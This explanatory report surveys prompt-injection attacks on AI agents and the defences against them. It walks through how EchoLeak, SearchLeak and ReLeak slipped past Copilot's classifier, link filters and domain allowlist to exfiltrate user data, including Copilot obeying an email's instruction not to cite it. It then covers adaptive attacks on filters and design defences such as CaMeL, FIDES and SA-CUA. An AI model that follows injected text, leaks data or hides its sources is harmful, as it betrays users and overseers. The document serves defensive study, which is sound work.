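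Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes four controls that the attack had to pass.

The first was a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reached Copilot's main model. It worked best on injections that looked like messages to an AI. The researchers' email read like instructions to the employee and never mentioned an assistant, so the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can be written about almost any topic, in almost any tone or language.

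The second control removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which has more than one way to write a link. Willison explains that the filter caught the usual form but missed a lesser-known one. It had the same gap for images, which was more serious because a browser fetches an image without a click.

The third was a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images. The browser enforces this list whatever the model writes, so it was a genuine security boundary, and it would have blocked an image on the attacker's server. But the policy was secure only if requests to the listed Microsoft domains stopped there. One Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker.

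Finally, Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed.

These controls checked inputs and outputs, but none of them limited what the email could affect once it was in the context. Ravia calls this gap an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares Copilot to a program that runs with high privileges on behalf of someone who has few, which is Hardy's confused deputy. The Teams service was a second confused deputy, because its domain was on the trusted list and it used that status on the attacker's behalf.

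As far as Aim knew, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected. Aim sold guardrails against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to call the existing ones inadequate, but later events support its view.

### What Microsoft changed, and what came through afterwards

Microsoft (2025) described its approach in July, a month after the disclosure. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Classifiers and carefully worded prompts are probabilistic. The deterministic defences include limits on the data Copilot can use, blocks on known ways of sending data out, and a requirement for the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but a person has to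 send it. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm, and a separate Microsoft guide advises developers to assume that injections are inevitable.

This principle is sensible, but it depends on finding every route by which data can leave. Researchers kept finding more routes, although Microsoft says it also looks for variants when someone reports one.

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes how a crafted link made Copilot search the victim's data. The browser requested an image address while the answer was still arriving, before Copilot had made it safe to display. Bing's image search, which the domain list allowed, then forwarded the data. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to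 flag it, as The Next Web points out.

In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed again. According to Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement.

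| | How the hostile text arrived | How the data left | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 flaw | Email | A link with hidden characters | Clicked the link |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | An image request, forwarded by Teams | Asked Copilot a question |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | A link to a Microsoft address | An image request, forwarded by Bing | Clicked the link |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Email | An image request, forwarded by Bing; a background service that opened links in files Copilot had created; code run in Copilot's sandbox | Asked Copilot for ordinary help |

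Two of the three ReLeak routes came from Copilot's ability to create files and run code. The domain list did not block the links in files, because it restricts only the browser, and a Microsoft server was opening the links. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, so the sandbox failure was instead a faulty implementation of a structural boundary.

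Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. It concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak.

Microsoft also introduced two controls in 2026 that act earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes one of them, another classifier that quarantines emails containing injections before they reach the mailbox. The other is an optional rule that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. This rule changes the design more because it separates outside mail from internal documents instead of inspecting them together. It also covers mail that has already arrived.

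The rule would probably have blocked the route that EchoLeak and ReLeak used. But it would prevent employees from asking Copilot what a supplier wrote about an invoice. Hostile text could also still arrive in a shared document or, as with SearchLeak, in a link.

### The arithmetic of stacked filters

Several imperfect filters can add up to a good one if they fail independently. Suppose the small firm puts three such filters in front of its mail agent, and each stops 90% of injections. An attempt then passes all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

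But an attacker can send more than one email. The probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A fourth filter of the same quality reduces this to about 10%, but sending 10,000 emails raises it back to about 63%.

The calculation also depends heavily on the filters failing independently. Filters trained on similar attacks tend to miss similar texts. If the second and third filters each miss half of what got past the earlier ones, instead of a tenth, the stack lets through 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. An attacker who sends 28 emails then has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. EchoLeak included an extreme case, in which the link filter and the image filter had the same gap.

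An attacker who adapts to the filters removes any remaining independence between them. A figure such as 90% describes how a filter performs on a fixed set of attacks, but this attacker keeps whatever passed the first filter and changes it until it passes the second. The resulting text may then work against every organisation that uses the same product. The attacker could also practise on a purchased copy, so the early failures need not alert the victim. Cato's researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts when they looked for ReLeak, so much of this work can be automated.

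### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much adaptation helps. They took 12 published defences. Some were against prompt injection, and others were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. The defences used four techniques:

- prompts that stress the user's task or forbid harmful output;
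- extra training on examples of attacks;
- separate detectors that screen what goes into or comes out of the model;
- hidden tests, such as a secret phrase that the model should repeat, which fail if the input has taken control of it.

Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that such evaluations usually rely on fixed lists of known attacks, or on automated attacks not tailored to the defence. They instead used a loop in which a program proposes attack texts, scores the results and uses the scores to improve the next batch. For each defence, they chose the version of the loop they expected to work best. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

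Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. One was Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. On a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and a similar defence, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

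The study also tested four detectors, though not Microsoft's. Three missed more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Combining detectors did not solve the problem.

These figures come from tests that assumed a strong attacker. The search program had access to each detector's confidence score, which someone emailing a Copilot user would not have, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. But an attacker doesn't need the scores, since the human participants succeeded in every scenario they tried, even with limited feedback. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

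The models in the study are now old. Newer ones refuse more often, as GPT-5.5 did when Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on OpenClaw. But the problem still seems to exist, since ReLeak worked against Copilot in the summer of 2026.

### What filters are good for

Filters are practical because a company can add them without changing the model or the rest of the system. Microsoft's new mail filter needs no configuration and is on by default for customers with its more expensive Defender plan. Coverage can still be incomplete. Copilot reads any shared mailbox its user can open, and Office 365 for IT Pros advises companies to check that shared mailboxes receiving outside mail have the right licence.

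Many attackers will also send known attacks without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some of these attacks, and call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence.

Alerts are perhaps the best reason to use filters. Microsoft Defender records injections that it detects during Copilot sessions and identifies the SharePoint file that contained them, so an investigator can remove the file before more people's assistants read it. In the example with three independent filters, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails to one firm sets off about 900 alerts from the first filter alone. The attacker's chance of success is about 5% after 50 emails, compared with 63% after all 1,000. A firm that reacts to the first few dozen alerts is therefore much safer, unless the attacker has practised elsewhere.

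### Declining to reveal a secret and never receiving it

A low success rate can mean that a defence removed the danger or that the model happened to behave well. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, designed a benchmark that separates these two explanations. It consists of three games:

- In the instruction game, the model has to summarise a document that also tells it to print a certain code.
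- In the confidentiality game, the context holds a record about a client the user may ask about, and another client's record with a secret code. A planted comment asks the model to reveal the code.
- In the capability game, the output of a tool urges the model to use another tool that the user's policy forbids.

Each attack has a paired control with the same task and the same permitted material but without the hostile part. If the model produces the code or the forbidden tool call in the control too, the benchmark doesn't count the attack as successful. The controls also show when a defence looks safe only because the model refuses everything.

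Before the model runs, the benchmark checks whether the secret or the forbidden tool's name is still in the text that the model will read. Alpay and Alpay can then split the total risk into two parts:

risk = q × p(open) + (1 − q) × p(closed)

Here q is the share of cases in which the forbidden item still reaches the model, p(open) is the probability of a violation in those cases, and p(closed) is the probability in the remaining cases. If a developer only adds a warning to the prompt, q stays at 1 and the risk depends entirely on how the model behaves. If the harness removes the secret, q falls to 0 and the model can reveal the secret only by guessing it, which is extremely unlikely for a random code. A model can more easily invent a forbidden tool call, so the harness should also check calls before running them. If that check misses a fraction r of forbidden calls, the risk that one runs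 is at most r times the risk that the model proposes it.

Alpay and Alpay tested two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 16 for each defence in two of the games.

| Defence | Secret revealed | Forbidden tool requested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 2 | 0 |
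| Removal of other clients' records | 0 | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tools from the text | 3 | 0 |
| All of these together | 0 | 0 |

In the confidentiality game, the filter for suspicious phrases seems to have worked fairly well, with two leaks in 16 cases. But the secret was still in the context every time, so in the other 14 cases the model just didn't repeat it. When the other client's record was removed, the result didn't depend on the model. That defence did nothing in the capability game, because removing an item protects only against that item. There were more leaks with markers around untrusted text than with no defence, although with 16 cases some of that difference could be chance.

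The instruction game was less informative because the attack almost never worked. The models printed the code only once, when markers surrounded the untrusted text, and never without a defence. The benchmark also detects only exact codes, so a model that paraphrased a secret would pass. More importantly, every record had a clear and correct label, so removal was almost certain to produce zero leaks, since a model can't copy text it never received. The experiment doesn't show how often a real company's records have the wrong label, or how larger models would behave when the secret is visible.

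### Permission checks at retrieval

A permission check at retrieval removes records that the user may not read before the model sees them. In guidance from September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend this check over instructions in the prompt. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises their advice: the search should run with the user's own permissions in the company's existing access system, and the results should go through a filter before they enter the context. An agent shouldn't be able to fetch a record that its user can't open in the normal application.

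They also recommend rejecting every tool call that no policy explicitly allows, and never giving a single agent all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta.

Copilot already checks permissions at retrieval. Microsoft describes its searches in the documentation as "security trimmed", meaning they return only what the user can open. If an employee can't open the salary file, no email can make their Copilot leak it. This is a considerable advantage over OpenClaw, where everyone who can message an agent shares its authority.

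The check limits the damage from an attack like EchoLeak but can't prevent it, because the employee was entitled to read everything that EchoLeak could reach. In the confidentiality game, the secret belonged to somebody else and could be removed without affecting the user, but Copilot is meant to work with the employee's own documents. Preventing the leak would require a rule about whether text from an outside sender may influence what happens to those documents, which a user's permissions don't include. Some later designs, such as CaMeL, add such a rule by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

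Checks at retrieval can also have bugs. On 21 January 2026 Microsoft identified an error that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies that should have excluded them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the error affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. According to Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, Microsoft replied that its underlying access controls had kept working and that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see.

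Two checks therefore applied to the same emails, and only the rule about confidential labels failed. The user's permissions govern every way of opening a mailbox, with or without Copilot. The label rule was an extra exclusion for Copilot, and when it missed two folders, Copilot kept working normally. Linux kernel developers had the same problem with overlooked authorization hooks. The new rule against external email is also an exclusion, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed too.

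## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data out of the plan

Microsoft put its filters around a context that already held both strangers' emails and private documents. CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the two earlier. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. The design grew out of a simpler proposal by Simon Willison.

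### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant built from two language models. The privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes it may misbehave at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between the two models and stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1.

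Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email as $VAR1 and send it to the quarantined model for summarising. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model only that it is ready. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. It never receives the email or the summary, since the summary could repeat a hostile instruction from the email. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then verify the choice and pass it to the privileged model.

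Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be hard to build and unpleasant to use. The protection would fail if a feature added later leaked untrusted text to the privileged model. An attacker could still send an email that persuades the user to copy private data into the attacker's web page.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., March 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, identified another gap. Willison (2025) describes the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the two values, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the values, and if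 somebody has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address. The controller would then follow the plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

### Bob's document, step by step

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

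```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes, type=Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. When it reaches a question for the quarantined model, it accepts only an answer of the stated type, so the third line can't return a paragraph of instructions. It also tracks which values each new value was derived from, and gives it provenance labels that record its sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are tokens that grant access. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

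Willison describes a simple policy under which the user must approve any email to an untrusted recipient. A policy can also use the list of permitted readers. In this example, the interpreter sends an attachment without asking only if the recipient is already allowed to read it. The user, Bob and a colleague named Carla can all read the notes, but only the user and Bob can open the project plan that Bob requested. If nobody has tampered with the notes, the labels are as follows.

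| Value | Content | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | Minutes of the meeting | Notes file | User, Bob, Carla |
| doc_name | "Project plan" | Notes file | User, Bob, Carla |
| address | Bob's address | Notes file | User, Bob, Carla |
| document | The project plan | Notes file, shared drive | User, Bob |

The document has two sources because the notes determined which file the interpreter fetched. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both sources. Bob is one of them, so the interpreter sends the email.

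Now suppose an attacker can edit the notes.

| Change to the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| A new sentence tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox | Nothing is forwarded, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| The attacker's address replaces Bob's | The interpreter stops and asks the user, because the attacker may not read the project plan |
| The name of the salary file, which only the user can open, replaces "Project plan" | The interpreter stops and asks the user, because Bob may not read the salary file |
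| The name of an outdated plan that Bob can open replaces "Project plan" | Bob receives the wrong document |

Willison's original design would have blocked the forwarding of the mailbox. CaMeL adds labels that catch the changed address and the salary file. Neither design stops the agent from sending Bob the outdated plan, because doing so breaks no rule.

CaMeL therefore combines a structural boundary with a configured control. The notes can't reach the model that writes the program, whatever the settings are. The policy is the configured part, and if it is too loose, the program may send the document to the wrong person even though its steps haven't changed. If the policy is too strict, the interpreter interrupts the user even when nobody has tampered with the notes, for example when Bob is a new client who isn't yet on any list of readers.

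The division also has a privacy benefit. The quarantined model's job is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer may be good enough. The company that runs the privileged model then sees the request but not the notes.

### What the guarantee covers

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. Control-flow integrity means the planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. Separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted data guarantees only control-flow integrity, while data-flow security depends on labels and policies.

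Unlike the stacked filters in the Copilot example, control-flow integrity doesn't weaken with repeated attacks. An attacker who tampers with a thousand sets of notes still can't add a step to the program.

But the guarantee has conditions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that designs of this kind trust the user, the planning model and the tools' code. The labels and policies also have to be correct. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planner reads it directly. Even without an attacker, the planner can misunderstand a request and write a harmful program.

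### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. It plants injections in the data the agent reads and counts how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by others supported the claim for security but found that agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL.

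*AutoDojo* (2026) compares agents with and without CaMeL on three of the four environments. The attack figures below are for a fixed set of injections.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |

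The newest of these models, GPT-5.4-mini, lost about 25 percentage points of completed tasks, compared with about 40 for GPT-4o-mini. Better planners seem to cope better with planning without seeing untrusted data, but they also gain less from the defence because they resist more injections without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence completed 70.2% of tasks and followed 0.3% of the fixed injections and 1.8% of those that *AutoDojo* generated. The case for CaMeL is that a low rate on known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts, as Nasr and colleagues showed for filters, though a buyer looking only at these numbers might prefer undefended Haiku.

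Some of the few attacks recorded as successful against CaMeL may not have succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a miscount of this kind in a test of a related design. The user asked for a booking at one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but its answer quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the answer contained the second hotel's name.

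In another test, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there were no attacks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. CaMeL also used the most tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) of any defence in *AgentSys* (2026). It used 6.09 million with GPT-4o-mini, while Progent and DRIFT, which also work outside the model, used 2.60 and 2.37 million. Foerster and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL for operating a computer screen used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

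Both *SecureClaw* and *AgentSys* promote competing systems, and CaMeL's results depend heavily on preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, explains that CaMeL's planner must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. Somebody must therefore document the format of every tool's results in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the format from the output itself. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats, and the original evaluation of CaMeL added them. A test without them would understate CaMeL's usefulness.

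### FIDES: labels in an ordinary loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an alternative to CaMeL from Microsoft researchers that doesn't need the whole plan in advance. FIDES keeps the usual loop, in which the model reads a result and then chooses its next call. It labels every piece of data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the sources may read it.

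The model's context has labels too. Once the model reads one untrusted email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every later tool call it makes. Under two general policies, an action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context, and a message may go out only if all its recipients are permitted to read the content.

Labels alone would soon stop most agents, because almost every task involves reading something untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, as Willison's controller does, and shows the model everything else. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, query a quarantined model about it, or open it, which makes the model's own context untrusted.

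Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. To determine whether there is a request, the planner queries the quarantined model for a yes or no and reads the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading. The yes or no comes from untrusted text, but a policy can make an exception for it because one bit is too small to hold an instruction.

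The CaMeL paper's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o separate the effect of the policies from the effect of hiding data. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged benign or wrongly scored.

| | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
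| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, whether or not data was hidden in variables. Hiding data mainly recovered usefulness. With the same checks in place, it gained about 8 percentage points on average over the ordinary agent, and 16 points with the stronger reasoning model o1. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and continuing.

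The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a source they had labelled as trusted. The designers of a real mail agent can't label data this way because they don't have a list of the attacks it will face.

FIDES can respond to events that CaMeL's planner would have to foresee, but it may cost far more to run. When Foerster and colleagues adapted both designs to operating a computer, FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

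### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to CaMeL is that the steps of some tasks depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, nobody can write the program before reading the list. Costa and colleagues put the share of such tasks in AgentDojo at 5% for office work, 10% for travel, 44% for banking and 43% for Slack. Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

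Foerster and colleagues reply that many tasks depend less on data than they appear to, because a good planner can write branches for the likely cases. Branches help when a mail agent looks up invoices, since there are few possible outcomes, but not when a user says "do what this email asks", because the stranger's text is then the instruction. The agent can use the labels to determine where the text came from, but not whether this particular user is right to rely on it.

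Another response is to give up on general-purpose agents. A 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, says such agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. It proposes patterns that restrict what an agent can do, and applies them to ten kinds of application, from simple assistants to software engineering. The small firm, for example, might let its mail agent choose among a dozen approved replies and do nothing else. The firm loses flexibility, but it knows beforehand which tasks the agent can't do, whereas CaMeL's users may not find out until a program fails.

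Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system of access rules and is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about policies. Kolluri and colleagues answer that the two general policies in FIDES are enough for most practical situations. But such general policies depend heavily on the labels, which can also be wrong. For example, Costa and colleagues infer who is allowed to read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

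Critics also worry about approval prompts. Whenever a policy blocks a legitimate action, the user has to decide, and people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues respond that the usual comparison is unfair because benchmarks let the undefended agent act without asking anyone, while real products don't. GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, for instance, asks for approval of every tool call that does more than read. The researchers therefore count how many approvals are needed if a person has to approve each consequential action that the system can't show to be safe. By this measure, basic label tracking reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without any loss of completed tasks.

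Their own agent, Prudentia, tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can avoid unnecessary conflicts, which reduces approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves time but makes each decision riskier. If the user overlooks a hostile line in the email, endorsing the email turns that line into a trusted instruction, whereas separate prompts would have shown the harmful action before it ran. The measurements don't capture this risk because they come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves.

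False data can travel along a permitted path, as the outdated project plan shows, and there is no general answer to this objection. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't summarise strangers' emails at all.

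The last objection is about side channels, which reveal information indirectly. Suppose a program opens a public web page only if a confidential file mentions a merger. The program never sends the file anywhere, but whoever runs the page can tell from the visit that a merger is planned. FIDES tracks data that moves directly, and Costa and colleagues accept that it doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the choice, order or timing of tool calls. To close these channels, a system would have to forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret. The researchers chose the weaker protection because it is practical, and web browsers and other systems use it too. This seems reasonable for most firms, since a leak of one bit at a time is much less useful to a thief than a copied document.

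### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL was easiest to apply to tools with clear meanings, such as a tool that sends an email to a named recipient. Clicks and keystrokes have no such meaning. An agent that operates a screen also has to see it to know where to click, and the screen may show a forum post or an advertisement next to a trusted program's buttons.

Foerster and colleagues kept the planner from seeing the screen and had it write a program with many branches. At each step, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the design retained 57% of the undefended agent's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark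 of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it retained 28%.

The branches also made a new attack possible, which the researchers call branch steering. They placed a false cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a legitimate step for handling cookie notices, so when the quarantined model located the false one, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Two additional checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second model, failed against some versions of the attack. The attacker still couldn't add a step to the program, but directing a planned click to the wrong object can do harm.

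SA-CUA, the system presented in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), lets the planner see part of the screen. It first covers all the content of a page or program, then uncovers the regions that only the site's operator can change, such as a menu. It finds these regions with fixed rules about the accessibility tree, the structured description of a screen that programs provide for screen readers. The model that proposes the rules receives the tree without its text, so hostile text can't influence its proposals. At run time, the agent may click and type only in uncovered regions.

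This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission. If a rule is missing, the planner can't see a harmless button, and the task may fail. An earlier system, untrusted content masking, instead hid what it judged untrusted, so a missed region exposed the planner to hostile text. In Seip and colleagues' tests with one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the earlier system left 44.1% of untrusted free text visible, while theirs left none.

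They also disagree with Costa and colleagues about whether small answers are safe. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, but an attacker can still use it to choose which branch the planner takes. A value of the right type can also be false. For example, if the user wants a Python package for printing coloured text and the agent finds a name in a forum post, the name could belong to a malicious package. In SA-CUA, a component that hasn't seen the post therefore works out the expected answer from trusted sources, including the planning model's own knowledge. Ordinary code compares that answer with the name from the post, and the planner may use the name only if they match. An attacker can block the task by causing a mismatch, but can't get a name of their choosing accepted.

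On one benchmark with planted attacks, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, while the version of CaMeL for computer use completed 18.5%. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA. These results come from SA-CUA's designers. The design also assumes that the user has listed the trusted websites and email contacts, and that nobody has broken into them. The comparison needs a trusted source that already has the answer, and there may be none for a new supplier's bank account number, which exists only in the supplier's email.

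*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* questions whether the split between planner and executor is necessary. In its system, TACIT, a single model writes code in an ordinary loop, and a type system checks where the data in that code may flow before the code runs. On AgentDojo, TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, and the only attack counted as successful was the one involving the hotel reviews.

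### Adoption in products

Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos looked for these designs in products in 2026. He writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL exists and that no mainstream harness has adopted either CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. The harnesses he names are Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. He advises assuming that attackers will control the model, and limiting the damage with sandboxes, egress controls and credentials kept separate from the agent.

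Microsoft has come closest to an exception. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers can add FIDES to an existing agent by changing its configuration and labelling data sources. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model and has a quarantined model process them. It can therefore serve as a structural retrofit, though Microsoft describes it as experimental and developers have to switch it on.

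One of the framework's defaults goes against the principle behind SA-CUA. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's results as trusted and public. As with the missing checks in the Linux kernel, the mistake can go unnoticed. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but every forgotten label would then interrupt an agent.

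Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second trial, in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. An attacker can post an issue in a public repository asking the agent for information from a private one. Once the agent has read both the issue and the private code, label tracking marks its context as untrusted and private, and a policy stops it from posting publicly. The feature is behind an experimental flag and covers only some of the tools in GitHub's server. That server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, so label tracking would miss a hostile passage that an employee had copied in from outside.

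McKerchar's claim therefore still seems right for people who use these products without modifying them. Neither of Microsoft's announcements adds label tracking to Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the attacks on a shared context were best documented.

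## Claude Managed Agents: moving credentials away from generated code

A simpler separation than CaMeL's has reached commercial products sooner. It leaves untrusted text in the model's context but keeps passwords and access tokens out of the environment where the agent's code runs. Claude Managed Agents is a useful example because Anthropic has described both its original design and the replacement. Developers choose a model, a prompt and a set of tools, and Anthropic runs the agent for them. Anthropic announced the service's public beta in April 2026 in its launch post, *Claude Managed Agents*.

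### One container for everything

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container. This was easy to build because the agent could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services.

But the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as credentials. Programs often receive passwords and tokens through environment variables, which are named values that other code in the same environment can usually read. A prompt injection therefore only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens could then start new sessions without the original session's restrictions and assign work to them.

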